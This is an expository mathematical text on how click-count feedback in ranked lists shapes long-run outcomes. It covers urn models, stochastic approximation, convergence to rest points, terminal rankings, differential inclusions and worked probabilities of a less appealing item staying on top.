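dS/dt = α S Σ (p_i − x_i)² / x_i

Every term is a square divided by a positive share, so S increases whenever the shares are changing and stays constant only where p(x) = x.

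In the worked example with α = 1/2, S is 0.40 when A has no clicks, 0.72 at the rest point where A has 69%, and 0.60 when A has them all, so its only peak is at the rest point. With α = 2, S is 0.40 when A has no clicks, 0.24 when A has 40%, and 0.60 when A has them all, so it has a peak at each end. A run that starts with A below 40% moves to the lower peak, where B has all the clicks. At α = 1, S is the average appeal of the items, weighted by their click shares, and it rises until the most appealing item has every click. For other exponents, S is not this average, and a higher S doesn't show that visitors are better served.

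If a Lyapunov function satisfies a mild condition on its values at the rest points, the limit set contains only rest points. If there are also at most countably many rest points, the click shares must converge to one of them. In the smooth model with α ≠ 1, each nonempty subset of the items has exactly one rest point where those items share all the clicks, in proportion to u_i^(1/(1−α)). A list of M items therefore has 2^M − 1 rest points. Because this number is finite, the shares converge whatever the items' appeals.

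One gap remains when α is below 1, because x^α is then infinitely steep at zero and the drift violates the theorem's first condition there. Germano and Sobbrio avoid a similar problem in their search-engine model by assuming that every site's score stays above some small positive number. In the smooth model, the feedback itself moves small shares away from zero. At α = 1/2, for example, A gets the next click with probability 13% when it has only 1% of past clicks.

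### Can a list settle on an unstable rest point?

S also stops rising at unstable rest points, so its rise doesn't rule out convergence to them, but noise can. Pemantle's *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations* proves that a run converges to such a point with probability zero if the noise near it stays strong enough.

After n clicks, the noise still to come is of order 1/√n. So however close the share is to the rest point, there is some fixed chance that noise carries it a distance of order 1/√n away, and the drift then pushes it further out. The noise after that is also of order 1/√n, so there is a fixed chance that it never brings the share back. The product of these two chances is a lower bound, the same at every moment of every run, on the chance that the run does not converge to the point. If a run did converge there, the chance of convergence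 given its history would have to approach one, which the lower bound rules out.

With many items, the noise must also act in a direction in which the rest point is unstable, so Pemantle requires noise that is "sufficiently omnidirectional". For example, with three items and α = 2, there is a rest point where two items split all the clicks equally. Near this point the third item's share tends to shrink, so the drift leads back to the point from some directions. But the split between the other two is unstable, and every click on either of them adds noise to it, so the list cannot settle there.

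Mathematicians sometimes call unstable rest points traps, as Brandière and Duflo do in the title of *Les algorithmes stochastiques contournent-ils les pièges ?* (1996), which means "Do stochastic algorithms get around traps?" Without noise, a run can stay at a trap. With α = 1/2, a share of 0% is unstable, yet an item that starts without any clicks stays at 0% forever. If the item starts with one click, the noise near 0% is weak and Pemantle's theorem does not apply, but the independent waiting times described in the last section cover this case. When α is at most 1, every item keeps collecting clicks without limit. When α is below 1, the noise in an item's count also becomes small relative to the count, and the item's share moves away from zero. *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010) checks such points at the edge separately for urns with two colours.

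Some rest points are neither stable nor unstable. In the list with α = 2 where a tenth of visitors always click A and another tenth always click B, A's share has rest points at about 12%, 36% and 89%. As the two loyal groups grow, the lower two rest points move together, and they merge at 27% when each group makes up about 15.1% of visitors. The drift is zero at the merged point and raises A's share on both sides of it. Mathematicians call such a point a touchpoint.

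A run can approach a touchpoint only from the side where the drift leads towards it. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991) shows that the run has a positive chance of converging to the touchpoint if the ratio of the drift to the remaining gap is below 1/2 near the point, and probability zero if the ratio is above 1/2. With a ratio of a, the gap shrinks like n^(−a), while the noise still to come shrinks like n^(−1/2). When a is below 1/2, the gap stays wider than the noise, and the run may never cross the touchpoint. When a is above 1/2, noise eventually pushes the run across, and the drift then carries it away. In the example, the curve p(x) is tangent to the diagonal at 27%, so the ratio tends to zero and convergence is possible.

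Touchpoints need an exact coincidence of parameters, so real lists will hardly ever have one, but near misses matter in practice. If each loyal group makes up 15% of visitors, the list has a stable rest point where A has only 25% of the clicks, and B can lead forever. With 15.5% in each group, that rest point disappears and A always ends up ahead. The drift near 27% is positive but tiny, so on a list old enough for the noise to be negligible, the number of clicks has to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁷ for A's share to rise from 10% to 50%. Nobody could tell the two lists apart from their traffic, even though their long-run outcomes are opposite under the theorems.

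### Every reachable attractor can win

Hill, Lane and Sudderth also proved that, with two items, the share has a positive probability of converging to any stable rest point. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski extended this to any number of items, with click chances that may depend on all the shares. Analytis and colleagues observe that the extension doesn't prove in general that the shares converge, or that stable rest points are the only possible limits. In the smooth model, we can prove that the shares converge by using the rising quantity S, and Pemantle's result rules out as limits the unstable points where the noise persists.

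When α is above 1, the stable rest points are those where one item has all the clicks. The others split the clicks among two or more items and are unstable, and noise in the unstable direction keeps the process from settling at them. A list of twenty items therefore has over a million rest points but exactly twenty possible outcomes, each with positive probability.

Benaïm's version holds for any attractor, including cycles. Either the run has a positive chance of ending in the attractor, or after some time it is certain to stay outside some neighbourhood of it. The second case arises when the run can't reach the attractor, for example because the item that would have to win starts with no clicks. The proof requires only that the run can enter the basin late enough. The remaining noise is then so weak that the run has a better than even chance of never leaving.

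In the worked example with α = 2 and one starting click each, B has about a 16% chance of getting every later click. When B has k clicks and A still has one, B gets the next click with probability 0.4k²/(0.4k² + 0.6), which is 40% for k = 1, 73% for k = 2 and 86% for k = 3. Multiplying these probabilities over all k gives the 16%. B's total chance of winning is higher, since B can also lose a few clicks and still win.

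A positive probability can be very small, though. If both items start with 100 clicks instead of one, B can still win, but its chance is roughly one in a million. The convergence theorems give the same result for both lists. Finding out how often each attractor wins requires solving the particular model, simulating it, or running the list many times.

### A limit that the equation cannot determine

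In Pólya's urn (equal appeals and α = 1), the drift is zero at every share, so the main theorem rules out almost nothing. Every interval of shares satisfies the theorem's conditions because it is connected, solutions that start in it stay in it, and it contains no smaller attractor.

The shares do converge, by a different argument. The expected next share equals the current share, and the share stays between 0 and 1. A random sequence with these two properties (a bounded martingale) always converges, but the limit differs from run to run.

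If A and B each start with one click, A's long-run share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. The probability of a sequence of clicks depends only on how many went to each item, not on their order. For example, A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and B, A, A has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. After ten visitors, A is equally likely to have gained any number of clicks from 0 to 10, each with probability 1/11.

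The order of the clicks carries no information, so the run is statistically identical to one in which a number X was drawn at random beforehand and each visitor then independently clicked A with probability X. If A settled at 80% of clicks, an analyst could not detect the feedback from that single log and would naturally conclude that four in five visitors preferred A, although visitors like the two items equally.

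The final split varies less when the items start with more clicks. If the two items start with a and b clicks, the first item's long-run share of clicks follows the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The standard deviation of that share is about 11 percentage points when each item starts with ten clicks and 3.5 when each starts with a hundred. Most of the randomness in the final split therefore comes from the first visitors, as in every model with shrinking steps.

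Renlund explains why Pemantle's result about unstable points helps little with Pólya's urn. The urn's drift vanishes on a whole interval, and the result shows only that each point in that interval has probability zero of being the limit, as is true of each value of any continuous random variable.

Pólya's urn looks like a curiosity, since it needs exactly equal appeals and exactly proportional feedback, and any steady pull in one direction changes its long-run behaviour. For example, Pemantle describes an urn that adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one ball of the other. The proportions converge to half and half in every run, although many people expect the urn to behave like Pólya's or to end up with a single colour.

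### How fast the shares converge

In the smooth model with α below 1, old deviations shrink like n^(α−1) and new noise like n^(−1/2). The slower of the two determines the convergence rate. At α = 1/2 the two rates are equal, which adds a logarithmic factor.

| Feedback exponent α | Deviation after n clicks shrinks like | Growth in clicks needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | n^(−0.5) | 4 times |
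| 0.5 | √(ln n / n) | slightly more than 4 times |
| 0.7 | n^(−0.3) | 10 times |
| 0.9 | n^(−0.1) | about 1,000 times |
| 0.95 | n^(−0.05) | about a million times |

If two equally appealing items compete with α = 0.9, and A gets 60% of the first 1,000 clicks through luck, A's share converges to 50%. Under the mean dynamics, however, it is still 55% after a million clicks and 52.5% after a billion. Few lists ever get that much traffic, so with an exponent of 0.9, the early clicks will visibly affect the shares on most lists for as long as they are in use, even though the theorem guarantees that this effect vanishes in the limit.

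When α is below 1/2, new noise swamps the remains of old luck. Renlund's central limit theorem applies, and it implies that the deviation after n clicks is approximately normal with variance

x(1 − x) / [(1 − 2α) n]

where x is the rest point. Without feedback (α = 0) this is the variance of ordinary sampling. At α = 0.4 it is five times as large, so a confidence interval that treats the clicks as independent would be less than half as wide as it should be.

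When α is above 1/2, early luck outweighs later luck. For equally appealing items, the deviation multiplied by n^(1−α) converges to a nonzero random number, according to the proof that Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite for the rate. This number retains the effect of the early clicks, and Renlund does not identify its distribution. Because it is not zero, one item eventually stays ahead for good, and a ranking by click count would keep it on top even though only early luck put it there. More exactly, the leader changes only finitely often when Σ 1/k^(2α) is finite, that is, when α is above 1/2. In the example with α = 0.9, A's surplus over B is 200 clicks after the first thousand, about 100,000 after a million and about 50 million after a billion, even as their shares draw together. The order of the items can therefore lock in with less feedback than their shares, which in this model lock in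 only when α is at least 1.

All these rates describe behaviour late in a run. They do not bound the chance that a list's shares after, say, 5,000 clicks are more than ten percentage points from their final values. Doob's inequality bounds the noise, but bounding the shares also requires knowing how the drift responds, and near an unstable point the drift magnifies small errors. Pemantle's survey leaves open how quickly the chances of being far from an attractor and of lingering near an unstable point fall with n. Gottfried and Grosskinsky describe the typical fluctuations around the equation's path when starting counts are large, but regard the behaviour of very young markets as intrinsically random.

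The urn that adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other is guaranteed to converge to an even split, but too slowly for anyone to observe. It models a list of two equally appealing items with α = 1, where about one visitor in 500 ignores the counts and picks at random. The drift is 0.002 times the distance to an even split, so halving a deviation takes about 2^500 times as many clicks, a number with 151 digits. If item A has 80% of the first thousand clicks, the mean dynamics give it 79% after a billion. Repeating the experiment with new visitors would not reveal the limit either, because the runs would appear to settle near different shares, as they would in Pólya's urn.

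## What changes when positions jump as soon as one item overtakes another?

The convergence theorems need click chances that change gradually with the click shares, and a list that sorts strictly by clicks does not provide them. In the worked example, A's chance of the next click drops from 3/4 to 3/7 as soon as B overtakes it, so the drift of A's share x is

F(x) = 3/4 − x for x > 1/2, and F(x) = 3/7 − x for x < 1/2

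The drift is +1/4 just to one side of a tie and −1/14 just to the other, so it jumps over zero. In the smooth model with α = 2, it instead passes through zero at the unstable rest point. The continuity condition fails only at a tie, but the order can't change without a tie.

Everywhere else the strict ranking is simpler than the smooth model. As long as the order holds, clicks are independent draws with fixed chances, so A's lead over B is a random walk. On average, the leader's margin grows by half a click per visitor when A is ahead and by 1/7 of a click when B is ahead.

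### The reinforcement assumption

Analytis and colleagues analyze this walk directly, working with the counts themselves and without a differential equation. The final version of their theory appeared in the *Annals of Applied Probability* in 2023. Write r for an order of the items, r(i) for item i's place in it, and q_i(r) for the average number of clicks that item i gains from one visitor who sees that order. The only structural requirement is that the distribution of what the next visitor adds depends only on the current order. A visitor may click several items or none, and a score may rise by fractions or even fall, provided that the changes have finite variance. They mention journals and universities as other cases, since a high rank attracts good papers and applicants, which help to preserve it.

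The theory compares items two at a time. Item i *quasi-dominates* item j if

q_i(r) > q_j(r) for every order r with r(i) < r(j)

so that i gains clicks faster than j whenever it stands higher, wherever the other items are. Item i *dominates* j if, in addition, i has some chance of pulling ahead whenever the two are tied. The reinforcement assumption requires that in every pair, either one item dominates the other or each quasi-dominates the other. (The definitions exempt pairs whose counts always change by the same amount.)

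The assumption requires only that at least one item in each pair get more clicks than the other when it ranks higher. In the worked example, A meets this condition whether or not B does, since A gets 3/4 of the clicks when it is on top and would get 60% even with no position bias. In the one-click model with β above 1, the more appealing item of any pair always has the larger weight when it ranks higher, so the assumption holds for a list of any length. The same reasoning applies to the position-based model. *Sequential Choice and Self-Reinforcing Rankings* (Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues, 2022) verifies the assumption for the cascade model and several models of choice from economics.

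The main theorem is that when positions jump as soon as one item overtakes another, the ranking stops changing after finitely many visitors with probability one, whatever the starting counts. Even two items with identical appeal end up in a fixed order if β is above 1.

### Why the lead changes come to an end

Suppose A has just moved one click ahead of B. At each step, its lead grows with probability 3/4 and shrinks with probability 1/4. By a standard random-walk formula, the chance that the lead never returns to zero is 1 − (1/4)/(3/4) = 2/3. If B is one click ahead instead, its lead grows with probability 4/7 and shrinks with probability 3/7, so the chance is 1 − (3/7)/(4/7) = 1/4. These chances don't depend on how many visitors have already come, because the walk depends only on the size of the lead.

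Every tie is therefore a fresh opportunity for the order to freeze. With ties broken at random, A wins the next click after a tie with probability 33/56, so the chance that the current tie is the last one is

33/56 × 2/3 + 23/56 × 1/4 = 111/224

or just under one half. The chance of ten or more further ties is about one in a thousand.

The general proof works the same way. Let ε be a fixed minimum chance that an item i, once ahead of j, is never caught. The chance that i gains the lead and loses it m times is then at most (1 − ε)^m, which tends to zero, so i can't keep gaining and losing the lead forever. Either i eventually stays ahead or, after some visitor, it is never ahead again. In the second case the two could still tie over and over. If i dominates j, each tie gives i a fixed minimum chance of getting ahead for good or staying level, so j can't keep pulling ahead. If the two quasi-dominate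 each other, the first argument applies to j as well. A finite list has finitely many pairs, so the whole order eventually stops changing.

Showing that ε exists is hard when there are more than two items, because the bias in the lead of i over j changes whenever other items swap places, so the lead is no longer a single random walk. The proof therefore groups visitors by the ranking they saw. Under each ranking with i ahead of j, the gains of i over j form a walk with an upward bias, which has a positive chance of never falling below its starting point. If none of these walks falls below its starting point, neither does their sum. The walks are independent and there are finitely many of them, so the chance of this is at least the product of their positive chances.

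For ten items, that product has about 1.8 million factors, one for each strict order in which i stands above j, and each factor is below one. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound on how many visitors a list needs before it settles.

### Which orders can last

A terminal ranking is an order that has a positive chance of lasting for ever, at least from some starting counts. The test uses only the click chances under that order. If every pair of items has some chance of gaining different amounts, an order r is terminal exactly when it contains no ties and

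q_first(r) > q_second(r) > … > q_last(r)

In other words, visitors who see the order must on average click the items in proportions that reproduce it.

If an order lasts forever, each item's count grows from then on like a sum of independent draws with mean q_i(r), so an item with a smaller mean than the one below it would eventually lose its lead. An item with an equal mean would too, because an unbiased random walk returns to zero with certainty. Conversely, if the means strictly decrease down the list and the initial leads are large enough, each pair's chance of ever reversing is below 1/M², where M is the number of items. There are fewer than M² pairs, so with positive probability none of them reverses.

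In the worked example, A's order is terminal for every β of 1 or more. B's order is terminal when B outdraws A from the top place, so the threshold found earlier also decides whether the wrong order can last:

β > 0.6/0.4 = 1.5

At β = 2, either order can last. At β = 1.4, B gets 48% of the clicks when it is on top, so it must eventually lose its lead. The lead shrinks by one click per 29 visitors on average, so a lead of 100 clicks takes about 2,900 visitors to vanish. At β = 1.49, the same lead takes about 30,000 visitors. At exactly 1.5, A is still certain to overtake B, but the average wait is infinite. Just above 1.5, B can stay on top forever, but a one-click lead lasts with probability only 1 − 1.5/β, which is about 6% at β = 1.6.

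Once the order has settled on r, the average clicks per visitor on item i tend to q_i(r). In the one-click model these are the click shares, so A's share tends to either 3/4 or 3/7. The remaining fluctuations are ordinary sampling error, as in a poll. If the list settles with B on top, the standard deviation of A's share after 10,000 clicks is about half a percentage point, without the extra variance that the smooth feedback produced.

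This limit law needs care because knowing that the order will never change alters the odds of individual clicks. When B leads by two clicks, it gets the next one with probability 4/7, or 57%. Among the runs in which A never catches up, that probability is 76%, because those runs exclude the sequences of clicks that would erase B's lead. With a lead of ten clicks it is 58%, and the difference soon vanishes as the lead grows. Analytis and colleagues prove that it doesn't affect the limits.

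The final order also determines how well the list serves visitors in the long run. In the position-based version of the example, visitors average 0.80 clicks each if the list settles with A on top and 0.70 if it settles with B on top. Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any bounded measure of the benefit visitors get from their choices.

### Longer lists

In the one-click model, each place up the list multiplies an item's weight by β. An order of M items is therefore terminal exactly when every item, multiplied by β, beats its neighbour below:

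β × u(place k) > u(place k+1) for k = 1, …, M − 1

Only neighbouring items need checking, because their inequalities together imply the inequalities for items further apart. But small violations of the order by appeal can accumulate down the list. At β = 2, four items with appeals 1, 1.9, 3.6 and 6.8 can stay for ever in that order, with the worst on top and an item almost seven times as appealing at the bottom. At β = 1.09, the estimate for news lists mentioned earlier, no item can stay above a neighbour that is 9% more appealing. Yet a list of ten items could still freeze with the last about twice as appealing as the first, if the appeals between them were evenly spread.

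Suppose the items fall into a better group and a worse group, and every item in the better group is at least β times as appealing as every item in the worse one. Then every terminal ranking puts the whole better group on top, and mistakes can last only within groups. Otherwise, some worse item would stand directly above a better one, and that pair would fail the test for a terminal ranking. If all the items are instead within a factor β of one another, every one of the M! orders is terminal.

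The cascade model, in which visitors read down and click the first attractive item, has its own version of the test. An item with appeal u can stay above a neighbour with appeal v if u > v(1 − u). When u is at least one half this holds for any v below 1, so an item that attracts half of the people who look at it can hold its place above any rival. Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues work through three items a, b and c with appeals 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4:

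| Order, top to bottom | Click chances in that order | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.80, 0.12, 0.032 | yes |
| a, c, b | 0.80, 0.08, 0.072 | yes |
| b, a, c | 0.60, 0.32, 0.032 | yes |
| b, c, a | 0.60, 0.16, 0.192 | no |
| c, a, b | 0.40, 0.48, 0.072 | no |
| c, b, a | 0.40, 0.36, 0.192 | yes |

The complete reversal c, b, a can last, but c, a, b and b, c, a cannot, even though they look less wrong. Both put c directly above a, and c is too weak to stay there. In the complete reversal, c only has to stay ahead of b, and b only has to stay ahead of a.

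The theory also covers some lists where the size of a lead matters. Suppose visitors react to a badge that appears when one item is more than 100 clicks ahead of another. One can give each item a virtual copy with 100 fewer clicks and rank the copies along with the originals. An item is then more than 100 clicks ahead of a rival exactly when its copy ranks above that rival, so the badge depends only on the enlarged ranking. Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues use this device, with a lead of one, to recover the herding result in Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model of people who copy earlier choices. The reinforcement assumption has to hold for the enlarged list, and this must be checked in each case.

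### When the starting counts matter

A terminal ranking may be unreachable from some starting counts. Analytis and colleagues give a deterministic two-item example in which item 1 gets the next click if it is strictly ahead, and otherwise item 2 does. Item 2 therefore gets every click from a start of 0–0, while item 1 gets every click from 1–0. Both orders are terminal, but each start leads to only one of them.

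Reaching an order once does not guarantee it a chance of lasting, as their second example shows. It has three items whose scores can fall as well as rise. Under the order 1, 2, 3, a coin toss decides whether item 1 gains 5 and item 2 loses 2, or item 1 loses 3 and item 2 gains 3. Item 3's score doesn't change. Under any other order, only item 3's score changes, rising by 1. The average gains under the order 1, 2, 3 are 1, ½ and 0, so the order passes the test. But if the scores start at 2, 1 and 0, the first toss makes them either 7, −1 and 0 or −1, 4 and 0. Both break the order, after which item 3's score rises forever and the original order never returns. The order could have lasted if the scores had been far enough apart to stay in order after a bad toss.

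Analytis and colleagues prove that if each item can be the only one whose count rises, whatever the current order, then every terminal ranking has a positive chance from any starting counts. The one-click model meets this condition because clicks only add to a count and every item has some chance of getting the next click. A long enough run of lucky clicks can always build the leads that an order needs. But the chance may be negligible in practice. In the worked example, if B starts 100 clicks ahead, the probability that A ever draws level is (3/4)^100, about three in ten trillion.

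### When the leader gets fewer clicks than the runner-up

The reinforcement assumption can fail because a ranking can put the leading item at a disadvantage. Suppose a site tries to help neglected items by putting the item with the *fewest* clicks on top, and β is 2 as before. The leader then ranks second. A gets 3/7 of new clicks when it leads, and B gets only 1/4 when it leads, so either item loses ground while it is ahead.

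With two items and some chance of a click for each, the possibilities are complete:

| | B gets over half when ahead | B gets half or less when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A gets over half when ahead** | either item may stay ahead for good | A stays ahead for good |
| **A gets half or less when ahead** | B stays ahead for good | the lead changes for ever |

The popularity ranking belongs in the first cell when β = 2 and in the cell to its right when β = 1.4. The reversed list belongs in the last cell when β = 2. If β were below 1.5, A would keep the most clicks even at the bottom of the reversed list, so it would stay there permanently.

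In the last cell, each item's share of the clicks tends to one half. This follows from a theorem in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1980), which covers two-colour urns and allows the chance of each colour to jump. In the reversed list the lead keeps returning to zero, and one can work out how often it takes each value. In the long run, A is ahead for about 69% of visitors, B for 14%, and the two are tied for 17%. When A is ahead, its lead averages only four clicks, whether there have been a thousand visitors or a billion.

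Both items in such a list have half the clicks, so the counts don't indicate their appeal, but the time each spends on top does. Visitors see B on top 7/9 of the time because B needs the extra exposure to keep up with A.

If the leader gets exactly half of the clicks, the two items keep overtaking each other forever, but less and less often. This happens, for example, when the items are equally appealing and there is no position bias. The difference between their click counts is then an unbiased random walk. After a million visitors, it is typically about a thousand clicks from zero and has returned to zero about 800 times on average.

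With three or more items, the order can settle even when the assumption fails. Suppose 60% of visitors want only items 1 and 2 and choose whichever is more popular, while the other 40% always choose item 3. When the order is 3, 1, 2, item 1 gets 60% of the clicks and gains on item 3. When the order is 2, 1, 3, item 1 gets no clicks and loses ground to item 3. Neither item 1 nor item 3 quasi-dominates the other, so the assumption fails. The order still settles, because whichever of items 1 and 2 is ahead gets all the clicks from the 60% and so stays ahead of the other. For two items, the assumption is sufficient and, apart from trivial cases, necessary. Analytis and colleagues leave open the exact condition for longer lists. It is hard to find because only orders that can recur endlessly matter, and identifying those orders requires already knowing the long-run behaviour.

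### Differential inclusions

The theory of strict rankings assumes that each item's chance of being clicked stays constant until two items swap positions. This assumption fails on sites that sort by clicks and also display the counts, and on sites whose visitors respond to anything else that varies with the shares. A more general method keeps the differential equation but modifies it at the points where positions jump.

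At a tie in the worked example, the drift has two competing values, +1/4 and −1/14. The repair is to allow both values and everything between them. The equation dx/dt = F(x) then becomes a *differential inclusion*,

dx/dt ∈ F(x), with F(1/2) = [−1/14, 1/4]

where F(x) is a set of permitted speeds, which contains a single number except at the tie. In a longer list, the set at a tie contains the drifts for all the orders that could break the tie, along with their weighted averages.

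Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, extended the main convergence theorem to such systems under mild conditions on F. Each set must be nonempty, closed, bounded and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members). The sets must also include all limits of nearby drifts, and the speeds must not grow too fast with x. With the usual assumptions on noise and step sizes, the earlier description of the limit set still holds, except that several solutions may now start from the same point, and at least one of them must stay in the set for all time.

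For the reversed list, this theorem fully determines the long-run shares. The drift points towards the tie from both sides, so every solution reaches one half and stays there. If A has all of the first 1,000 clicks, the solution reaches the tie at 8,000 clicks. The drift must average to zero at the tie, so A's average click chance there must be one half. This happens only if 7/9 of visitors see the order in which A's click chance is 3/7 and 2/9 see the order in which it is 3/4. Borkar and Shah (2023), in *Remarks on Differential Inclusion limits of Stochastic Approximation*, study such long-run mixtures for differential inclusions in general.

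Under the popularity ranking, the set of speeds at the tie is still [−1/14, 1/4], but the drift now points away from the tie on both sides. A solution that starts at one half can stay there for ever, because the set contains zero, or leave in either direction at any time. The theorem therefore leaves three candidates for the limit of A's share: 3/7, 1/2 and 3/4. The random-walk argument rules out 1/2, because a list can return to the tie only finitely often.

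There are also two common ways to fill in the jump at an exact tie. Krasovskii's version includes the drift at the tie itself, while Filippov's uses only the values on either side. Borkar and Shah show that Filippov's narrower version is valid if no exact value of the state has positive probability. Click counts don't meet this condition, since 17% of visitors to the reversed list arrive at a tie. The choice makes no difference in the worked example, because random tie-breaking gives A a chance of 33/56, halfway between 3/7 and 3/4. A site that did something unusual at ties, such as showing neither item, would need Krasovskii's wider version.

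The inclusion is most useful where feedback is partly smooth and partly abrupt. Suppose the site in the worked example also shows the counts, and visitors respond to them with exponent α = 1/2. When A is ahead, the odds of a click on A are 2 × 1.5 × (x/(1 − x))^(1/2). These equal x/(1 − x) at odds of 9 to 1, so A's share has a rest point at 90%. When B is ahead, the factor 2 × 1.5 becomes 1.5/2, and the rest point is at 36%. A is ahead at the first rest point and B at the second, so both orders can last. Displayed counts alone, with α = 1/2, always led to a split of 69 to 31, so here the sorting creates the lock-in and the counts widen the gap between the two outcomes. For any α below 1, B's rest point lies on B's side of the tie exactly when β is above 1.5. This is the same threshold as before, because near a tie the two counts are almost equal and displaying them favours neither item.

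The inclusion theorem gives no probabilities for the different limits. The later paper *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* (2009) addresses convergence to an attractor with positive probability, but the size of that probability still depends on the model. The limiting shares also don't always determine whether the order settles. A's share tends to one half both in the reversed list, where the lead keeps changing forever, and in the smooth model with equal appeals and α = 0.9, where one item eventually takes the lead permanently.

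## How often does a less appealing item end up on top?

The test for terminal rankings identifies which orders can last. For two items in a strict popularity ranking, an exact formula also gives the chance that each order lasts.

### The chance for two items

Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues derive the formula for any click chances. In the worked example with β = 2, recall that a one-click lead lasts forever with probability 2/3 for A and 1/4 for B, and that the click after a tie goes to A with probability 33/56 and to B with probability 23/56. Hence

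- A takes the lead for good with probability 33/56 × 2/3 = 88/224,
- B takes the lead for good with probability 23/56 × 1/4 = 23/224,
- the counts tie again with probability 113/224.

A new tie puts the list back where it started, so it delays the outcome without changing the odds of 88 to 23 against B. B therefore ends on top with probability 23/111, or about 21%.

B wins the first click in 41% of runs and ends on top in 41% of those. If A wins the first click, B's chance of ending on top falls to 7%.

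For other values of β above 1.5, let t_A and t_B be the chances that the next click after a tie goes to A or to B. Then

P(B ends on top) = t_B (1 − 1.5/β) / [t_B (1 − 1.5/β) + t_A (1 − 2/(3β))]

| β | Chance that a one-click lead for B lasts | Chance that B ends on top | Average number of visitors before the last tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | infinite at 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 6% | 7% | 35 |
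| 1.8 | 17% | 15% | 11 |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 6 |
| 3 | 50% | 32% | 2 |
| 4 | 63% | 37% | 1 |
| 10 | 85% | 44% | 0.3 |

As β grows, the first visitor almost always clicks the item the coin toss put on top, and that item almost always stays there. B's chance of ending up on top therefore approaches 50%, however much people prefer A.

The wrong order also becomes permanent early. At β = 2, the last tie comes after six visitors on average, so a site that began checking its list after a hundred visitors would usually never see the leader change.

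Measured values of β can be much smaller. At the estimate of 1.09 for news lists, with appeals of 0.51 and 0.49, B ends on top in 27% of runs, and the last tie comes after about 340 visitors on average. Small position effects can therefore leave two similar items permanently in the wrong order, though this mistake matters least to visitors when the items are similar.

### What a head start is worth

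Suppose B begins k clicks ahead at β = 2. A must close the gap one click at a time, each time with probability 3/4, and then win from a tie. A's chance of ending on top is therefore

(3/4)^k × 88/111

With no head start, A ends up on top 79% of the time. A five-click head start for B cuts this to 19%, and a ten-click head start cuts it to 4.5%. A seller could make B the favourite by faking just two clicks before the first real visitor arrives.

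If A begins five clicks ahead, B's chance of ending on top falls from 21% to less than 0.1%, because B must first close five one-click gaps, each with probability 1/3.

Under a strict ranking, only the difference between the click counts matters, so B is as likely to end up on top from 10,005 clicks to 10,000 as from 5 to 0. In the smooth model with α = 2, where visitors respond to click shares, a five-click lead would barely help B at 10,005 to 10,000. In that model, B wins about 31% of the time if both items start with one click and almost never if both start with a hundred. Under a strict ranking, its chance is 21% in both cases.

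In a smooth model with α = 1, the more appealing item is certain to win from any starting counts. If the site also fixes the display order, the item with the largest product of visibility and quality takes the whole market, according to *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*. B would be certain to win if the site always showed it on top at β = 2. With α = 1, luck affects which item wins only when early clicks determine the display order.

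### Longer lists

The formula covers only two items, and nobody has a comparable formula for the chance of each final order in a longer list. But the test for terminal rankings lets us count the orders that can last.

If β exceeds the ratio of the largest appeal to the smallest, ten items can end up in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. The most appealing item is not on top in nine-tenths of these orders.

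For smaller β, we can use an example of ten items, each 10% more appealing than the next, so the best is about 2.4 times as appealing as the worst. We can count the terminal rankings by adding items to the list from best to worst. Each new item can always go at the bottom, because it is less appealing than all those already placed. It can also go directly above any item that is less than β times as appealing as the new item.

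At β = 1.2, only the item just added is close enough, so each of the last nine items has two possible places, giving 2⁹ = 512 orders. At β = 1.3, two placed items are close enough, so the second item has two possible places and each of the last eight has three, giving 2 × 3⁸ = 13,122 orders.

| β | Orders of the ten items that can last |
|---|---|
| 1.09 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 512 |
| 1.3 | 13,122 |
| 1.4 | 98,304 |
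| 2 | 2,580,480 |
| above 2.36 | 3,628,800 |

These orders are not equally likely. Many must have tiny probabilities, and most of the probability may fall on orders close to the ranking by appeal.

Adding an item to the list can also let a less appealing item stay on top when it otherwise couldn't. At β = 1.4, B can't stay above A in a list of two. If a third item C with appeal 0.5 joins them, the order B, C, A can last, because 1.4 × 0.4 exceeds 0.5 and 1.4 × 0.5 exceeds 0.6.

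### Visitors who ignore quality

If visitors respond only to position, the final order contains no information about the items. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) studies a recommender that shows M items from a larger collection and sorts them by past selections, keeping tied items in their current order. Its proof that the order eventually stops changing covers only two items, where each visitor selects the top item with probability p, the lower one with a smaller probability q, and otherwise nothing.

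The items swap places only if the lower one catches up and is then selected next. If it is one selection behind, the probability that it ever catches up is q/p, which is below 1. The expected number of swaps is therefore finite, so the order eventually stops changing. By symmetry, each order is equally likely to be the final one.

The conclusion is right, but Tennenholtz and colleagues' upper bound on the expected number of swaps, p/(p − q²), is too low when p and q are close. They count only one return to a tie before each swap, but the leader can win the selection after a tie and then lose its lead again. When all returns are counted, the chance of another swap is (q/p)² and the expected number is q²/(p² − q²). For two equally appealing items at β = 1.09, this gives 5.3 swaps, but their bound is 1.8.

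Under their rules, an item that the site doesn't show can't gain selections, and a tie doesn't change the order. When the collection is larger than the list, the M items in the first list therefore stay there permanently. If the site picks the first ten items at random from a hundred, then in 90% of runs the best item never appears.

For visitors who do care about quality, Tennenholtz and colleagues rely on simulation. They show one run in which good items rose to the top and another in which poor items did. Both outcomes are therefore possible, but two runs are too few to show how often each occurs. When poor items end up on top, every later visitor loses something, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of visitors (the paper calls this linear regret).

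The chance that B ends on top also depends on how the site breaks ties. In the worked example, it is 22% instead of 21% under Tennenholtz and colleagues' rule with a random first order. It is 33% if the site breaks every tie in B's favour, for instance by sorting tied items alphabetically when B's name comes first, and 11% if the site breaks every tie in A's favour.

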